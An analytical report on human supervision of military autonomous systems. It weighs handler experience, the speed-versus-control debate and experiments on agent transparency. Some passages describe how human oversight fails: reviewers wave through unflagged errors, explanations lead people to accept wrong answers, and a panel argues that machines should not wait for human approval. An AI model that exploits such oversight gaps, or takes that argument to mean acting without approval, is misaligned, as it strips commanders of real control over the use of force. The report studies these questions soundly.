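Search draws the broader lesson that unexpected machine behaviour can still be correct. Aircrews usually treat a surprise as a malfunction, which makes sense for software that follows fixed rules. But if one corner of a patrol area closed, a human pilot would adjust the route slightly and carry on along the boundary, whereas the software might cut across the corner to cover more ground. An operator who took that for a fault would lose the improvisation that the Air Force is paying for. This example is hypothetical, though, and on the flight Search describes, the surprising turn was wrong, so his old instinct to step in was right.

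His remedy is an "agent manual" for supervising such software on any aircraft, like the Air Force's manuals for flight test and medical evacuation, which cover many aircraft types. It would rate risk by how hard a task is for the machine. A pilot with 20 years of close air support in the F-16 might struggle with the B-2's stealth mission, while software trained for close air support in a rectangular area might switch to a strike mission more easily than to close air support in an area of another shape. The manual would therefore break missions down into tasks such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release, and operators would compare the inputs they expect that day with those the software was trained on.

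Search proposes expressing the ratings as probabilities. Simulators could map how reliable the software is at each task, and operators would then adjust for worse sensor data in combat and for how much attention they can spare. A fighter pilot racing to an interception might manage one instruction every five minutes, so a task that needs frequent instructions should be rated more difficult for that pilot than for an operator at a desk on the ground.

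Wood values the handler's "gut feelings" because in a fast fight nobody has time to study a machine's reasoning. But Search thinks that untrained intuition will lead operators to reject whatever they don't understand, and that software's tendencies can be measured even when they look random. The two approaches could work at different times. Before take-off, probabilities can determine which tasks to hand over, and instructors could use them to train the quick judgements that operators make in flight, which is roughly what Search proposes.

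### Who finds the errors

Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and now chief technology officer at Lockheed Martin, complained in January 2026 that industry had "kind of punted the evaluation" of AI to its customers. In the speech, which Marjorie Censer reported for *Aerospace America*, he said no company would deliver an F-35 and leave the buyer to find out whether it works. Martell wants manufacturers to do far more verification themselves. He also wants users to learn to evaluate "when and where this tool is useful", since AI is a statistical technology that sometimes works, given the right data and the right use. On that reasoning, people need to know a system's errors before they decide to use it.

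A handler's experience is a limited guide to rare failures, because they take a long time to show up. A robot that fails at one crossing in ten has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 29 crossings in a row, if the crossings are alike and independent. A handler who has watched 29 clean crossings can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 10 percent. The same confidence in a rate below 1 percent takes about 300 clean crossings. That is more than any handler will watch, but a manufacturer can run that many in testing.

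### When the software changes

A handler's experience is also tied to one version of the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* describes a flight on 24 February 2026 in which an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet ran test tasks under Shield AI's software, switched to Anduril's without landing, and repeated them. An Air Force officer called this kind of software "essentially the pilot in the seat". A handler who had learned how the jet behaved under Shield AI's software could not assume it would behave the same way under Anduril's.

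Retraining can be nearly as fast. Lockheed Martin announced the same month that engineers had taught an F-35's target-identification model a new class of emitter "within minutes" and reloaded it for the next flight. The announcement does not cover how pilots would learn what else the retraining had changed, or who would check the model in the time available.

An update that makes the robot more accurate can make the team less accurate. Suppose the robot misjudges 10 of 100 crossings, all in low sun, and the sergeant knows this and takes over whenever the sun is low. Together they get all 100 right. An update then cuts the robot's errors to five, but these occur on shaded roads, where the sergeant has learned to trust it. The robot now gets 95 right instead of 90, while the team gets 95 instead of 100. Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*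 that engineers should design updates to stay compatible with what users have learned about which cases the software gets right.

People do not reliably correct a mistaken understanding of a machine's limits on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it perform worse, and notes that people tend to assume a new version is an improvement.

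A situation that is new to both handler and machine is even harder. The sergeant may have watched the robot on a hundred roads and never seen it meet a crowd. Wood accepts this, and says that someone who knows a system also knows not to count on it in a new environment. That advice helps if the handler can tell that the environment is new, but Search points out that what is hard for software can be quite different from what is hard for a person. A patrol area with an odd shape looks ordinary to a pilot, who would have no reason to be careful, and the software may not detect that the area is unusual either.

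### The handlers' reply

Defenders of the view can answer that a machine's own account is just as vulnerable to these problems. An update can change the explanations along with the behaviour, and software that has never operated in a crowd may explain its actions badly when it does. A handler who is told about an update at least knows that their experience with the machine is out of date. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a finding that merely telling users about an update can help repair their trust after failures.

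Handlers can also requalify, as pilots do when they move to another aircraft. Wood wants handlers present when the machine is retrained as well as when it is first trained, so that they see each new version while it is still making mistakes. The US Air Force has taken a step in this direction by having its Experimental Operations Unit work out how to use the new aircraft before the formal test phases end, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*. It also helps that the aircraft's flight-safety software is separate from its mission software, so what a handler knows about the jet's basic flying should still apply when the mission software changes.

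Identical vehicles running the same software version also have an advantage over dogs, which differ in temperament. The vehicles should share most of their faults, so what a handler learns about one can apply to all of them. Search wants his manual to spread such lessons across the fleet.

ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 a fighter pilot gave one of the uncrewed jets broad tactical instructions and left its software to work out the manoeuvres. To be a handler in Wood's sense, a pilot who already has a fighter to fly would also have to attend the software's training and requalify after each significant update. That would take time, and the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. On 28 September it was still choosing its supplier of mission software, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve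 multiple milestones*. Some of the crews' experience so far may be with software that the fleet will never carry. At the time of the February flight, the Air Force was not considering Anduril's program for the first batch of aircraft.

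## The views that machines should not wait for an answer, or must always get one

A fighter pilot can learn the habits of one uncrewed jet, or perhaps several, but nobody can learn the habits of every machine in a swarm of two hundred or step in each time one behaves oddly. Some military researchers conclude that machines should not wait for people at all once a fight begins. Their opponents conclude that a person must decide on every use of force, because nobody knows beforehand which machine is about to make a mistake. Both groups object to a machine that asks for help only when it detects something unexpected. The first group objects that it would still wait too often, and the second that it would not report errors it failed to detect.

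### Why waiting could lose a fight

In October 2020 Army Futures Command, the US Army's modernisation headquarters, hosted a panel of AI experts who argued for speed. Reporters could attend only if they named no participants, so Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reports the arguments without naming the speakers.

One argument for not waiting is that approval takes time. Before a person can approve a shot, the machine has to send an image, the person has to look at it, and the answer has to travel back. One panellist called that "an eternity at machine speed". If two armed robots spot each other at the same moment and only one needs permission, the other will probably fire first.

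Using many drones makes the delay worse. If each of 200 drones asked one question every ten minutes, their operators would get a question every three seconds. Having drones ask only when they encounter something unexpected may not help much, because many of them are likely to encounter the same smoke or decoy at once.

A machine that needs permission to fire cannot fire once the enemy has cut its radio link. A person needs at least one clear picture, and often video, to approve lethal force responsibly, so a short text message would not be enough. The enemy can jam a connection that carries video or bomb the transmitter.

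Finally, the panel argued that people who approve every move will approve only moves they understand. Programs that learned chess, Go and StarCraft by trial and error found winning tactics no person had thought of, along with many bad ones. For similar reasons, one scientist on the panel thought the field had put too much emphasis on explainability. Another compared military AI to a car's fuel injection, a computation he did not want to take part in. But engineers can check fuel injection on a test bench, and it doesn't involve deciding whether someone is a legitimate target.

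### Soldiers who kept interrupting the swarm

The panel's evidence came largely from simulations in the System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU) programme, which the Army ran with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to DARPA's *SESU*, the programme aimed to let a unit of 200 to 300 soldiers, with many cheap autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles, hold off a much larger and better-armed force. In the simulations, real soldiers commanded virtual swarms that could organise themselves, recognise threats and deal with them. A programme expert told the panel that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them", and that this slowed the machines down.

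That is an observation about how soldiers behave. The published account doesn't say how often they interrupted, how much delay each interruption caused or how many fights the interruptions changed. The expert's best-known line, "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose", is a prediction. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reported that the slowed units lost to companies with less human involvement. The magazine drew on Breaking Defense's account of the conference, but that account reported no such result, and DARPA's page on the completed programme lists no results.

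Even a clear defeat in these simulations would only weakly support letting machines fight alone. The panel accepted that AI could manage such a battle only in a radically simplified setting. Neither press account mentions civilians, decoys or mistaken targets. If the virtual machines rarely shot at the wrong thing, interrupting them could only slow them down, because there were almost no mistakes to correct.

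The soldiers also interrupted the swarm on their own initiative, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the machines had asked them anything, so the finding is mostly about operator surprise. The panel attributed the interruptions to micromanagement, but a supporter of the teammate view could answer that people will keep interrupting a swarm if they cannot see what it is about to do, and that better reports would have given the soldiers less reason to interrupt. To settle this, the researchers would have had to run the same battles with and without such reports.

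Another DARPA programme, Squad X, produced a result that fits the speed view poorly. It gave small infantry units drones, sensors and AI, and its manager, Philip Root, expected the units to decide faster than their opponents. In AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, he reports that they decided more slowly but dominated the battlefield. The units with AI planned in depth and prepared several courses of action, while their opponents decided quickly because they could only react.

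Root, too, gave no figures, and he was describing his own programme. In Squad X the AI helped people to see and plan, so the result is weak evidence about a duel between two machines that have already found each other. It suggests that much of the advantage in a fight comes before that point, when a machine may still have time to ask a person.

### The speed view in US policy

US joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and the text is unclassified but still not public. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, its new chapter on the future of targeting would have AI initiate actions that people initiate now. That would replace human consent with a veto at most. The passages Bloomberg quotes leave open whether people could stop a strike or only monitor it.

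The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it. But it warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. Bloomberg noted that this came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, but could not tell whether the text drew on lessons from that war.

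The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop added that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Critics had doubted years earlier that such restraint would last. In 2020, after the SESU simulations became public, the computer scientist Stuart Russell predicted that human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war", as Smithsonian magazine reported. Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, pointed out that the United States objected to Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, then adopted the practice against Japan after Pearl Harbor.

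A person can also remain formally in charge without having time to check anything, as critics warned at a Washington hearing in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

When Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he argued for speed mainly in how the armed forces buy and adapt equipment, so the command is a less clear example of the speed view than it first appears. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) quotes his complaint in the speech that "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system built to adapt. The command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes from the Pentagon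 memo of 30 November, is about building cheap uncrewed systems in quantity and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying equipment worth more than one's own losses. The mission does not mention who approves a strike.

In early December the command was still a plan. Under the memo, the Pentagon was to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command was to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, and officials were to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress passed no legislation, Hegseth could delegate powers he already had, according to the memo. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up a component command under the new command.

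The command could still move practice towards the speed view without anyone ordering it. If machines arrive faster than the services can train supervisors, each supervisor will have to watch more of them, and individual consent will be harder to maintain. The memo also set a December date for directing the services on career fields in robotics, so the planners have at least considered staffing.

### Moving the decision to before launch

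Supporters of speed can argue that a person still makes the decision, but makes it earlier. A monograph published in January by the US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a lethal autonomous weapon, and to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement process. On this reasoning, a commander who chose the area, the kind of target and the hours of operation could have exercised that judgement even if nobody approved the individual shot. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that with responsible design and experienced operators, such weapons can make the use of force more ethical as well as comply with the law.

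Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier decisions cannot substitute for control during the attack itself, because the judgements the law requires depend on the circumstances at the time. If people cannot keep up with a weapon, it may have to be designed and used at human speed. This answers the legal concern, but a force that slows its weapons may face an enemy that does not slow its own.

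### Why a person might have to decide every time

The control view, that a machine must always get an answer before it acts, rests on the risk of errors that nobody flags. An armed robot that asks only when its confidence is low will fire without asking if it misidentifies a trader's lorry as its target with high confidence. If it needed a person's consent to fire, someone would at least see a picture of the lorry first.

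Suppose, as an invented example, that armed robots propose 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are mistaken, and that their software marks 100 proposals as doubtful, including 40 of the mistakes. If the robots ask only about the doubtful ones, people review 100 proposals and never see the other ten mistakes. If people must approve everything, they review another 900 proposals to find those ten. If they catch half of them, they prevent five wrongful strikes, or one for every 180 extra reviews. That could well be worth it if a strike might kill a family. But nearly all of the 900 proposals would be sound, and a reviewer who has just approved 80 in a row may not look closely at the next one.

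In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that under the laws of war, people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine, however rarely it errs. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, so the user has to judge in advance every strike it could make, across the whole area and period of its use, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits.

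It therefore wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of all others. Armed forces could use them only where there are no civilians, and people would have to be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off.

The ICRC does not ask for a separate human decision on every strike. The guns that defend warships against incoming missiles already fire without one, and under its proposal they could continue to do so, within limits and with a person able to stop them. The argument from speed is strongest for these guns, because an incoming missile leaves almost no time to ask a person. The two sides disagree much more about weapons used against people. Under the ICRC's proposal, no machine could choose a person as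 its target, however good its record.

A machine that asks only when it is uncertain would not meet the ICRC's demand either, because the user would still have to answer for the strikes it makes when it is not uncertain. The ICRC's position also leaves little room for the unexpected tactics that the Army's panel admired, at least in the choice of targets. It does not rule out a swarm finding an unexpected way around a hill, because the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it navigates autonomously. For the same reason, the ICRC's argument does not cover whether an unarmed scout should ask before using the ford.

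### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains in August 2009. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision he made 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

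Ramos uses the story to argue that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks soldiers can read such a scene from context and behaviour, while software only compares it with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

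The shooting does not fit his conclusion well. The men who could see the target reported it, and their leader considered the reports before deciding, which is all that a consent rule requires. The mistake got through because nobody noticed anything wrong, and supporters of the control view expect machines to fail in the same way. Three sources agreed, but their agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. If the snipers and the gunners both knew from the intercepts that the enemy was close, they were more likely to mistake any movement on the ridge for the enemy.

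Ramos concedes that a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He does not specify which contradictions, but one could be a conflict between the target's location and the known position of other Rangers. That warning would have been useful even though Ramos himself had no doubts. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for something similar, such as a system that automatically checks targets against public maps and sends anomalies to a person for review.

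A machine that made the decision itself might have done no better than Ramos, since it could have received the same misleading reports. And no one can know from a single mistake how often his judgement had prevented one. Because a human made the decision, there was someone to answer for it, and Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Such accountability matters for discipline and for the law, but it did not protect the two men who were hit.

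### What would refute each view

If the speed view is right, a force whose machines wait for people will lose to one whose machines do not. Armed forces could test this in field trials with real jamming and an opponent free to adapt. The view would be wrong if the forces that waited won about as often, or if machines that acted alone hit so many friendly soldiers and civilians, or wasted so much ammunition, that the losses outweighed the benefit of the time saved. A fair trial would also have to include forces whose machines ask only when in doubt, because they might win even if forces whose machines always wait for approval lose. Supporters could still say that next year's enemy will be faster. That may be true, but the view cannot be tested if they say this after every trial.

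The practical part of the control view can also be tested. Testers could plant mistaken targets that the machine does not flag, and count how many a person catches when reviewing every strike. If reviewers missed nearly all of them, requiring consent would add delay and little protection. It might even do harm if a long run of sound proposals made reviewers worse at judging the doubtful ones. Better machines could also weaken this part of the case. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that any ban based on the technology of the day is vulnerable to progress.

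The rest of the control view does not depend on error rates. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said that machines that target people autonomously cross a moral line, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Someone who agrees could accept that a machine makes fewer mistakes than Ramos's platoon and still refuse to let it choose whom to kill. Deptula's claim that autonomous weapons can make war more ethical would not persuade them, because they object to the machine making the choice, whatever the result.

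## Whether reports and explanations improve human decisions

*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a survey of US Army research, calls it misuse when a supervisor approves a robot's bad plan and disuse when the supervisor overrules a good one. A message that only makes the supervisor trust the robot more will reduce disuse but increase misuse. To improve decisions, a message has to help the supervisor tell good plans from bad ones, so the most useful experiments count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

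### Choosing between two plans

Some of the best evidence for transparency comes from Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants played an operator defending a base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. For every mission, a software agent offered two plans and recommended one. Participants also received outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. In five of every eight missions, this information supported the recommended plan. In the other three, it made the second plan the right choice.

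Each operator completed eight missions at each of the three levels in Chen's model. The agent showed only its plan at the first level, added its reasoning at the second, and added projected outcomes and their uncertainty at the third. Operators made better choices as the level rose. Barnes and colleagues report that misuse and disuse fell at the two higher levels. Neither workload nor response time increased.

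Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions, so blind trust was a poor strategy. But the agent was wrong far more often than any army would tolerate in the field, and a supervisor who sees three bad recommendations in every eight has good reason to stay alert. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the same display would help someone catch one bad plan in 200.

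*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar base-defence task. The simplest display was a map with the vehicles' positions and proposed routes. A second display added the agent's reasoning, and a third also showed the uncertainties in its plans. With more transparency, participants performed better and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. They did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond, which Stowers and colleagues consider a small drawback.

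Barnes and colleagues, summarizing the follow-on to Mercado's experiment, divide the levels differently and include reasoning in even the simplest display. They report that information about uncertainty improved decisions overall. The gain was clearest in correct rejections, though correct acceptances followed the same trend. Participants' trust ratings did not rise significantly, so people can evidently make better use of a machine without feeling more trust in it.

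In Mercado's experiment, the agent went wrong because its plan did not account for facts that the operator had, like the sergeant who knows that friendly troops now hold the hill above the ford. The experiment did not test a machine that misreads its sensors and then displays reasoning based on the misreading.

### How much to show

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies of this kind for Australia's defence science agency. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments by Julia Wright and colleagues, adding more information made it worse. Barnes and colleagues describe convoy experiments by Wright's team in which operators supervised an uncrewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. An agent suggested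 a new route whenever something unexpected happened. Short written reasons reduced misuse, but superfluous detail hurt performance.

The added time and effort also vary. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes a 2014 experiment by Tove Helldin in which people classified targets with no help, with an agent's proposed answer, or with the answer and its reasoning. Seeing the agent's reasoning improved performance but slowed decisions and raised workload. Participants thought that more training with the agent would have made them faster.

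Extra information can help busy operators. Chan also cites a study of intelligence and surveillance work in which information about the context of an agent's decision helped only when the task was demanding. People may have managed the easy version well enough without it. How much information an operator can use seems to depend on the operator's other tasks and on whether the extra information is relevant to the decision.

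Researchers disagree most about whether the display should show uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017) that showing it may reduce trust and make a system seem harder to use. In the two Army studies described in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose with transparency up to a point, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Barnes and colleagues report similar results for a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Showing predictions improved situation awareness and trust, but adding uncertainty brought no extra benefit.

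The better test, though, is whether people reject more of the plans that would have failed. Trust is the wrong measure because a display should lower trust in doubtful plans. A sergeant who learns that the robot has a 70 percent chance of getting across the ford, for example, ought to trust the plan less.

The kind of automation matters too. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments in plant control. In two, automation ran individual components, and people benefited from seeing what it was doing. In the third, automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit disappeared. A robot that plans and drives its own route is closer to the third case, so the benefits seen with simpler automation may not carry over to it.

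### A robot that explained itself and still made mistakes

Most early experiments used agents that were never wrong. Wright and colleagues tested one that made mistakes, according to the US Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). Participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers and a small robot move through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to what they encountered, but the robot sometimes misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing. It always gave reasons for its actions and stated the outcome it expected. In some trials it also displayed the logic behind its decisions.

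After participants had seen one error, they rated the robot as less reliable, even if it made no more errors. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they remained less sure of those ratings than people who had never seen an error. They also trusted the robot less and thought it less intelligent and less safe. Displaying the logic did not prevent any of these effects, and it raised trust only when the robot was gathering or filtering information.

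Lower ratings after an error are reasonable, since people who have seen a robot fail know more about it. The result is bad news mainly for designers who hope that a good explanation will make up for poor performance. It also fits the handler view, because participants learned how reliable the robot was mostly by watching it. However, they could only watch and rate the robot, not stop it, so the experiment does not show whether its displayed logic would have helped a supervisor prevent the error.

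### Four rules for when a robot explains

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, studied timing in a search-and-rescue task in the video game Minecraft. A robot moved through a partly collapsed building while a participant watched its video feed and marked victims and structural damage on a paper map. A hidden researcher drove the robot and sent its scripted messages. In each mission, four blocked routes and four unexpected openings led the robot to leave its planned path.

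The 60 participants each completed two 20-minute missions under one of four rules:

- The robot explained every change of plan without being asked, and answered further questions.
- It explained only when the participant asked.
- It explained only when asked, but participants had practised starting conversations with it during training.
- It never explained, though it still sent ordinary status updates.

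Chiou and colleagues added the third rule because most people in the pilot tests never asked anything. The training partly worked. Trained participants asked more questions than the untrained group, mostly for reports of where the robot was and what it was doing, but they did not ask "why" more often.

The choice of rule made no statistically significant difference to how many victims participants marked correctly, how accurate their maps were, how hard they found the work or how much they trusted the robot. For victims marked correctly, the p-value was 0.73, so chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 73 percent of the time. Maps were more accurate under the first rule than under the third (p = 0.02), but this difference would not pass a common correction for comparing all six pairs of the four rules, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

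Chiou and colleagues nevertheless recommend a moderate number of explanations and a robot that volunteers information. That advice rests mainly on a regression, which looks for a statistical relationship between how often people and robots exchanged each type of message and how well they did. It accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in victims marked and 15 percent of the variation in map accuracy. There are several reasons for caution:

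- The count of explanations included only answers to "why" questions. A reason that the robot volunteered counted as ordinary information, so the count says little about the rule under which it always explained.
- The analysis treated each person's two missions as separate observations.
- Participants who were already doing well may have asked a moderate number of questions because they were following the robot closely.

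Explanations also had little chance to help in this task, because participants could often see the rubble in the video feed and the robot never made a mistake for them to catch. Participants whose robot always explained also rated their Minecraft experience lower, at 3.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.7 for those whose robot explained only on request. This difference in experience may have hidden a benefit of explaining without being asked.

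Chiou and colleagues argue plausibly that robots should volunteer information instead of waiting to be asked. To ask a question, a person has to work out what is missing, word the question, send it, watch for the answer and take it in. If the robot sends the right information at the right time, the person only has to notice it and take it in. Asking is hardest when the operator is busiest, but a robot that sends too many messages also adds work, because the operator has to sort through them.

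### The crew member that had to be asked

A series of drone experiments shows what can happen when a machine does not volunteer information. Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers described one of them in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018). Three crew members flew a simulated drone to photograph targets, communicating by text chat. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled altitude and speed, and a photographer adjusted the camera and took the photos. Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory had built a software agent that could take the pilot's place.

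Of the thirty crews, ten had the software as pilot, ten had a newly trained volunteer, and ten had an experimenter who knew the task well and exchanged information with the others at the right moments. The crews with the software scored about as well overall as those with a volunteer pilot, but dealt with individual targets less efficiently. The crews with the experimenter did best.

The software could ask for information it needed and answer questions, but it rarely anticipated what its teammates would need to know. A clear photograph depends on the drone's altitude and speed, so a good pilot tells the photographer about any change before the drone reaches the target. If the photographer has to ask, the answer may come too late for a clear picture, and the crew has to spend more time on that target.

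Cooke, Demir and Lixiao Huang wrote in *A Framework for Human-Autonomy Team Research* (2020) that the habit spread, and the human members gradually stopped anticipating each other's needs as well. A robot in a platoon could do similar damage without giving a false report if soldiers got used to asking it for everything and began to tell each other less.

These results are only suggestive, because there were just ten crews of each type. The experimenter also knew the task better than anyone else, which gave those crews an advantage besides the volunteered information. But Chiou and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the drone studies, cite a related analysis in which one member of a team of three improved how the whole team worked by giving and requesting information at the right time.

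Machines that communicate more can also make people perform worse. In the Army-funded dissertation *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, Lakhmani (2019) paired participants with a simulated robot in a task resembling a cordon and search. Some robots only gave information, while others also asked questions. Participants found the robots that asked questions more likeable and intelligent, but missed more targets when working with them. Operators' preferences are therefore a poor guide to how often a machine should speak.

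### How an explanation can sell a wrong answer

People can take an explanation as a sign that a machine is competent, whether or not they check it. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked participants to judge the tone of reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped them, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

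An invented example shows how an overall score can hide the problem. Suppose a robot recommends 100 crossings, of which 80 are safe and 20 are not:

| | Safe crossings approved | Unsafe crossings approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 81 |

The total barely changes, but the explanations lead to seven more unsafe crossings. If refusing a safe crossing causes a half-hour delay and approving an unsafe one means losing the robot, the explanations have done serious harm. If an experiment reported only the total, the explanations would appear to make no difference.

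Explanations sometimes do reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the expected benefit. In their maze experiments, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the explanations made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. Barnes and colleagues report a similar benefit in a simulation by Ning Wang and colleagues. People who understood the basis of a robot's decision relied on it less often when it was wrong, and they made better use of even low-ability robots.

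At the bridge, an operator can easily check the robot's explanation that "the gap is 1.2 metres and I need 1.5" if the picture shows something of known width. Nobody can check an explanation like "Multiple factors indicate elevated risk", though it may sound thorough.

Recent studies of language models support the same conclusion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more accurate. People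 judged the model's accuracy better when its wording reflected its own confidence.

The participants were civilians answering questions at a computer, with no enemy and little at stake. A soldier whose life depends on the answer may check more carefully, or may have no time to check. But the risk is probably greater with fluent language models than with the icons and short phrases used in the Army's experiments.

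### People, machines and the two together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. That gap was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in tasks that involved choosing between options, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. Whether the AI explained its advice or displayed its confidence made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

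People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People who know the subject can apparently tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are nearly guessing often overrule it when it is right.

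Supporters of the speed view could cite these figures to argue that having a person approve a capable machine's every decision will make the decisions worse. But the comparison with the better partner matters less where law or policy requires a person to decide. The choice there is between a person with advice and a person without it, and advice helped on average. Few of the experiments resembled military teamwork, in which a person and a machine hold different information and depend on each other over many hours. All of them appeared before mid-2023, and machines have improved a great deal since then, so the person is probably the weaker partner in more tasks today.

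The two experiments on language models support the finding that explanations alone add little. They also suggest that readers can do better when they get sources or honest signals of doubt. Mercado's results are consistent with this, because the operator had outside information to compare with the agent's reasoning.

### The Air Force's battle-management trials

In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of short trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They tested software that advises battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, so they are evidence about decision aids, not robots. In the second trial, in Las Vegas that summer, six industry teams and one Air Force team wrote programs to match weapons and aircraft to targets. Crews using the software then competed against crews without it.

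*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports results that Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave to The War Zone. The software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, Claude said, a program could recommend an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed some of the faults on the two-week schedule and expected people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

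The eight seconds do not include that checking. If a battle manager needed a minute to check each of the ten options, the process would take a little over ten minutes, which is still faster than 16 minutes but by a much smaller margin. The display could shorten the checks by listing which factors the program had considered. An entry reading "weather: not considered" beside the infrared weapon would show an experienced officer what to check, and would be quicker to read than a paragraph on the option's merits.

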